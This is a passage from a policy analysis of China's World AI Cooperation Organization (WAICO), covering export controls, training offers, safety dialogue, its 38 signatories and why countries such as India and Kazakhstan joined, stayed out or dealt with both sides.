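The ministry's stated reasons include preventing misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), a spokesperson calls the revision "routine", says it is not aimed at any particular country, and promises that "the vast majority" of AI technologies will remain freely exportable. Chinese companies have continued to release models. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-media-affiliated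 account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

In July, lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no pressure to stop publishing weights, although newspapers were reporting that Beijing might restrict its best models. He thought the labs might not know of the plan, officials might disagree about it, or the restriction might be narrower than a general move to closed models. The October draft fits the last explanation. It also fits Kristy Loke's prediction, in the same collection, that Beijing would prohibit clear misuse and had little incentive to impose a blanket ban.

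Even narrow controls weaken the contrast between Chinese openness and American restriction. A developing country's government that wants independence would prefer to have a strong model on its own servers, but the draft is strictest about this kind of access when the developer has not released the model openly. Access through a Chinese company's website remains uncontrolled but leaves the customer more dependent. Blablová wrote in August that erratic US policy might make China look like the steadier partner, but that is harder to argue now that customers have both governments' licensing rules to follow.

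In its statement, the commerce ministry also promises WAICO members "more facilitation and support" for technology exports they need to build capacity, share technology and make rules together. The ministry does not say what this means in practice. If it means faster licences, countries would have a concrete reason to join, and China would be using export policy to reward its partners, much as Washington does.

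### Training that the UN also wants

WAICO's programme overlaps with the UN's. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, Guterres promoted a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing. Graylin reports that more than 20 countries had offered centres for a related UN training network. Participants had sent in over 1,500 submissions, in which most non-government groups ranked safety first while governments prioritised capacity building.

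Ten days later Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. Graylin sees a chance to connect these programmes with the UN fund, so that a trainee or a shared data centre could serve both.

The Chinese offer is small, though, at 1,000 training places a year. Even if China reserved them all for the 37 other signatories, each would get about 27, enough to train a team in one ministry. The cooperation centres could matter more, but their value depends on budgets and equipment that Xi did not specify.

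Abram's case for cooperation between the EU and China does not depend on WAICO. He wants them to work together on selected problems, particularly misuse that crosses borders, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. He also thinks Europe could learn from China's early rules on labelling AI-generated content and from its registry of algorithms. He recognises serious obstacles. The EU's AI Act restricts uses such as social scoring and facial recognition in public spaces, which are more common in China. European law also aims to protect citizens from the state, while Chinese law empowers the state to protect the social and political order. The two sides could agree on methods for labelling and cybersecurity without settling that difference.

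### A channel on safety

Some analysts saw an opening on safety in Xi's speech. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in DigiChina's forum that the speech contained his first known reference to "loss of control" over AI. In January, he had raised loss of control over future technologies in general. He also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might mean he worries about flaws in the design of models as well as their misuse.

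Arcesati does not conclude that Chinese leaders fear misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. "Control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to define human control more broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI.

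Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group focuses more on how prominently Xi raised safety, which leaders used to mention near the end of their remarks or in a list with other topics. Lu thinks Beijing considered the danger distant while Chinese models lagged, but now needs to address it to be a credible leader. Lu leaves open whether action will follow and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the general-purpose models behind AI applications. Neither Lu nor Arcesati infers that WAICO will work on loss of control.

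Graylin's conversations in Shanghai support their caution. His contacts told him that for Chinese regulators "safety" mainly means control of information, and that labs treat it as compliance. He expects proposals about cyber, chemical and biological misuse to get further than those about loss of control. Several contacts, though, favoured an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Paul Triolo, Graylin's co-author, is more impressed by China's growing network of safety institutes. He singles out the Shanghai AI Laboratory for its technical skill, but finds little public evidence that it can legally demand access to companies' models before release.

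The clearest progress has come through direct talks between Washington and Beijing. In May 2026, before the signing, a Brookings analysis proposed that the two governments cooperate against AI misuse by nonstate actors through non-binding guidelines, some intelligence sharing and an emergency hotline, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. The consultations planned for that month therefore produced an arrangement that covers the two countries with the most advanced developers, which WAICO cannot do unless the United States joins.

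WAICO could still be useful to countries that buy AI. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to "jailbreak", or trick into breaking their safety rules, than comparable Western ones. If members jointly asked for better testing, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to provide it.

### Old projects under a new name

Blablová's main argument is more sceptical. On the evidence available in August, she thought WAICO looked mostly like an "institutionalized container" for work China already did with individual countries. Basu had listed some of that work in May, including an AI centre in Shanghai for the BRICS group of emerging economies and another with Laos, and expected WAICO to expand and consolidate it. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, Thome (2026) also found in August that little was known about the organization or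 how it would fit China's wider plans.

Putting old projects into a permanent organization could still make a difference. A small country has little leverage when it negotiates alone with China, but at an annual Council it could compare terms with other countries and make joint requests. Caster would add that regular meetings build networks among officials, whatever the projects achieve. The promise of easier technology exports is also new, and it applies to WAICO's members as a group. Blablová's description is still the best one for the training and the regional centres.

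### Engagement or boycott

Graylin considers two interpretations of WAICO. In the competitive one, China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent before the UN agrees on anything binding. In the complementary one, WAICO supplies training and computing that the UN also wants to provide. Graylin judges the competitive interpretation "right about intent" and the complementary one right about substance.

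This is a fair description of what China had announced by July. It is less reliable as a forecast, because WAICO had not yet chosen its leaders or first projects, and China's intentions will affect both. The two interpretations also overlap. If standards spread with technology, as Blablová and Abram expect, a course on Chinese models helps the recipient country and also extends China's influence.

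Graylin concludes that Western governments should engage with WAICO, because ignoring it would leave AI training in the Global South to China just as the UN has made it a priority. He suggests that they seek observer status, join technical work on evaluation standards and link WAICO's programmes to the UN fund. Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance* carries an earlier and bolder appeal from the journal *Nature*, whose editors urged governments in 2025 to "get on board". They had in mind a body that would coordinate AI regulation, but the treaty that followed gives WAICO little power to do so.

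The State Department's draft letter is instead aimed at keeping partners out altogether. Caster gives a better argument for staying away than the letter does. He argues that Serbia's membership lends early European legitimacy to an organization that exists to normalise an alternative to rights-based governance. An observer would also lend some legitimacy, though less than a member, and could leave more easily.

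Graylin judges arrangements with Beijing by whether they improve on the present situation and give outsiders something new to verify. Observer status would be an improvement, since a government could learn which standards WAICO was drafting and object early. But it would give outsiders little new to verify, because WAICO has no evident power to inspect anyone's AI. The technical work on evaluations looks more valuable for verification, provided that Chinese developers submit their models to the resulting tests.

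## Why developing countries joined, stayed out or dealt with both sides

Governments in the Global South wanted help with AI before China offered them an organization to join. No government objected to China's 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity building, not even the United States or India. The Group of Friends behind the resolution drew more than 120 representatives to a meeting in New York on 5 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Zambia's ambassador to the UN, Chola Milambo, argued there that AI must become more inclusive and equitable to serve the Global South's development priorities.

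That support required little commitment, because the resolution is not binding and members of the group mainly attend meetings. Even if all 38 WAICO signatories belong to the group, about half of its eighty participants have not signed the treaty, though some of those are UN bodies rather than states.

Graylin and colleagues report that governments prioritised capacity building at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026. This is better evidence of what they wanted, and WAICO's programme has the same order of priorities. At WAIC ten days later, a former president of Mongolia, Nambaryn Enkhbayar, told a panel that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries must first be able to seize the technology's opportunities. India's World's *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* quotes the remark. Mongolia was not among the first 37 signatories,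 so sharing this view did not always lead a country to sign.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres publicly supported the project. He attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua. His presence made it easier for governments to present their signatures as support for the UN rather than for China. But Guterres was endorsing wider participation rather than WAICO's rules, which did not yet exist. He was also promoting a UN fund that would do much of the same work.

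### From 29 signatories to 38

Bu, Chen and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, that no country had formally announced before the 16 July ceremony that it would join. Twenty-nine signed that day and eight more on 30 and 31 July. The count had reached 38 by mid-August, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the same figure on 9 November, so the count grew for about a month and then stopped.

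SESEC lists the first 37. The table follows that list but counts Russia as European:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (15) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
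| Americas (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (4) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

It is unclear which country was the 38th. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026), an article in the Astana Times, names Egypt and Qatar among the countries that signed on 16 July. This is probably a mistake, because Reuters counted ten African and twelve Asian countries at the ceremony, which matches SESEC's list, and that list includes neither Egypt nor Qatar. One of them could still have signed in August.

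The signatories include many of China's neighbours and several governments under US sanctions, but also large democracies such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members signed in July.

SESEC also reports an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the first 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure is too high. By the UN's 2025 estimates, the 37 countries have about 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 40%. China has 1.4 billion of these, and the other 36 members have about 1.9 billion, or 23% of the world's people. Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil account for about 750 million of that 1.9 billion.

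The unidentified 38th signatory cannot close the gap, because even Nigeria, the most populous country it could be, would raise the signatories' share of the world's population to only about 43%. If India had signed, its 1.5 billion people would have raised the share to 58%.

### What members get that others do not

The most specific offer is Xi's 5,000 training places over five years, followed by cooperation centres with ASEAN and the African Union. *India's World* also lists a centre with BRICS and more support for using Chinese AI applications abroad. But Xi offered the training to developing countries in general, so a country may be able to send officials to Shanghai without signing anything.

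Open-weight models are not a benefit of membership either, because anyone can download them. In the last week of June 2026, more than two weeks before any government signed, Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models. India's World reports that this was 78% more than American models processed.

Only members get a vote in the Council, a place on the platform that matches buyers with suppliers and, since October, China's promise of easier technology exports. That promise came too late to explain any of the 38 signatures. Lesotho's vote in the Council would count as much as China's. Having a vote probably matters most to countries outside the OECD and the G7, because they have had little say when richer countries drafted principles for AI.

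### The reasons governments gave

Kazakhstan has explained its reasons in the most detail. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, compared AI to basic infrastructure such as electricity and the internet, according to Kemelova. He said countries now compete for talent, computing power and data, and for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules". Kazakhstan already has an AI law, a national supercomputer and its own language models, so it is looking for more than basic training. It has offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office for Central Asia.

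The governments of Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have not publicly explained their reasons in comparable detail, so their motives have to be inferred. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) places Brazil's signature within a widening dialogue with China on digital infrastructure, cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. A government in the middle of such commercial talks has little reason to refuse a treaty that imposes so few obligations.

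The Chinese Foreign Ministry reports that Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, to sign. This suggests that Jakarta saw WAICO mainly as an economic project. South Africa's motives are less clear. It belongs to BRICS along with China, Russia and Brazil, which have all signed, but India is also a member and has not signed.

Among the smaller African members, Zambia's position is the clearest. Milambo's speech in May was about the Group of Friends and did not mention WAICO, but the aim he described, AI that serves development priorities, is close to WAICO's. Zambia had also co-chaired that group with China for two years, so signing continued an existing relationship. Togo sent Cina Lawson, its minister for digital transformation, to Beijing to sign in person. Ambassadors signed for Sudan, Tanzania and Dominica, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry.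 A signatory's rank is only a weak sign of how much a government cares, since using an ambassador already in Beijing also costs less than sending someone else.

Chinese officials say the purpose is independence. On 26 October 2026, Guo said that every country should gain the underlying ability to develop AI for itself and find a path suited to its own conditions. He was presenting a progress report on China's 2024 capacity-building plan, in which access to the technology is the starting point and independent development is the goal. A supplier with products to sell may have little incentive to reach that goal quickly. Still, member governments could hold China to the promise by asking each year how many of the trained officials now build or adapt models at home.

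### Why signing falls short of endorsement

The July signatures made only half of Basu's May 2026 finding out of date. Basu found that developing countries had backed none of China's new institutions, but 37 governments besides China's have since signed up to one.

Basu's other finding, that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy, holds up better. Signatories can still decline to ratify, and those that ratify will join an organization that has not adopted any standards. They have agreed to discuss common rules, which a government can do because it wants Chinese rules, wants to weaken them, or wants the training and does not care much about the rules. Basu also observed that many developing countries see value both in human rights safeguards and in China's approach, which puts the state and public order first, and signing the WAICO agreement does not require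 them to give up either.

Joining WAICO would mean more if governments wrote its standards into their own law, or bought Chinese systems because the standards favoured them, but neither can happen until the Council meets.

### The countries that stayed away

Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference. Even excluding the organizations, many governments must have attended without signing.

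India sent a delegation led by a joint secretary, a senior civil service rank below minister, but did not join. The magazine India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to poor relations between India and China. The Indian government has given no prominent explanation of its own.

India had less need of what WAICO offers because it belongs to Pax Silica and can convene its own summit. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit, whose declaration had 91 signatories within days, according to ANI's *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026).

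Staying out of WAICO keeps India out of Chinese-led rule-making, but it does not reduce the country's dependence on American and Chinese AI models. Indian companies use Chinese models, and some start-ups begin on the best American models and then move to Chinese ones, which industry executives say can cut the cost of running a service to about a tenth. Public money has not yet produced an alternative. The government spent 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it set aside for AI in the year to March 2026. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns against deeper dependence on either country because "access can be shut down overnight".

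India may not be able to ignore WAICO for long. Beijing plans to expand it through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, and India belongs to both.

Several other absentees have ties to Washington to protect. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are in Pax Silica, and the two Gulf states want American chips for large data centres. Oman is the only Arab Gulf monarchy on the list of the first 37. Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Nigeria and Mexico are also missing, and none has given a prominent public reason. Mexico sends most of its exports to the United States, which may explain its absence. Nigeria and Thailand have no such obvious reason to stay out. They may be waiting to see whether the organization does anything, and membership remains open to them.

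Staying out of WAICO has not exempted countries from US controls. Washington's chip-licensing rule of October 2026 covers Thailand and Singapore, which did not sign in July, as well as three countries that did. Any government that stayed out to keep its access to American hardware has gained little so far.

### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) records that it had also signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) connects the two decisions to the country's "multi-vector" foreign policy of keeping working relations with competing powers rather than aligning with one. Kazakhstan has long borders with both China and Russia. Four of the five Central Asian states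 signed in Shanghai, so Kazakhstan's absence would have been conspicuous.

Kazakhstan hopes that joining Pax Silica will bring in money. *Kazakhstan's Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment* (Alimzhanov, 2026) calls joining "an investment signal". In return, Kazakhstan offers mostly mineral resources. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025, and 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors that year came from Kazakhstan, a share second only to Canada's. It also processes nuclear fuel and metals, and one company plans a plant that would produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors.

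Kazakhstan wants WAICO to give it influence over standards and the status of a regional hub. These aims are in some tension. The government plans a cluster of data centres of up to one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and will need a very large number of advanced chips to fill it. If WAICO's matching platform brought Chinese suppliers into the same buildings, American officials would probably ask who had access to the chips.

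In its draft letter, the State Department threatens that a country in a competing initiative could lose its place in Pax Silica. The Times of Central Asia finds the concern understandable, since the coalition exists to build trusted supply chains and protect sensitive technology, but argues that Washington's response should depend on what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether that affects particular projects. The evidence so far suggests it has agreed to very little. Excluding Kazakhstan would also deprive the coalition of its largest uranium producer, even if American utilities kept buying Kazakh uranium.

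Kazakhstan was still the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO on 7 September, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO*, a report from Радио Азаттык, a Central Asian outlet of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. The report also said that Kazakhstan had reportedly been asked to choose between them. It is unclear whether Kazakhstan has replied.

No second country is known to belong to both groups, though Qatar would if it is the 38th signatory. On the August figures, more than half of the UN's 193 members belonged to neither group, even if every EU country is counted as part of Pax Silica, so talk of rival camps exaggerates the groups' combined size.

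Kazakhstan can postpone the choice for now. WAICO has taken no decisions that could conflict with Kazakhstan's promises to Washington, and Kazakhstan's signature does not oblige it to ratify. Ratification or a WAICO office in Astana would be harder to explain to the State Department than the signature alone.
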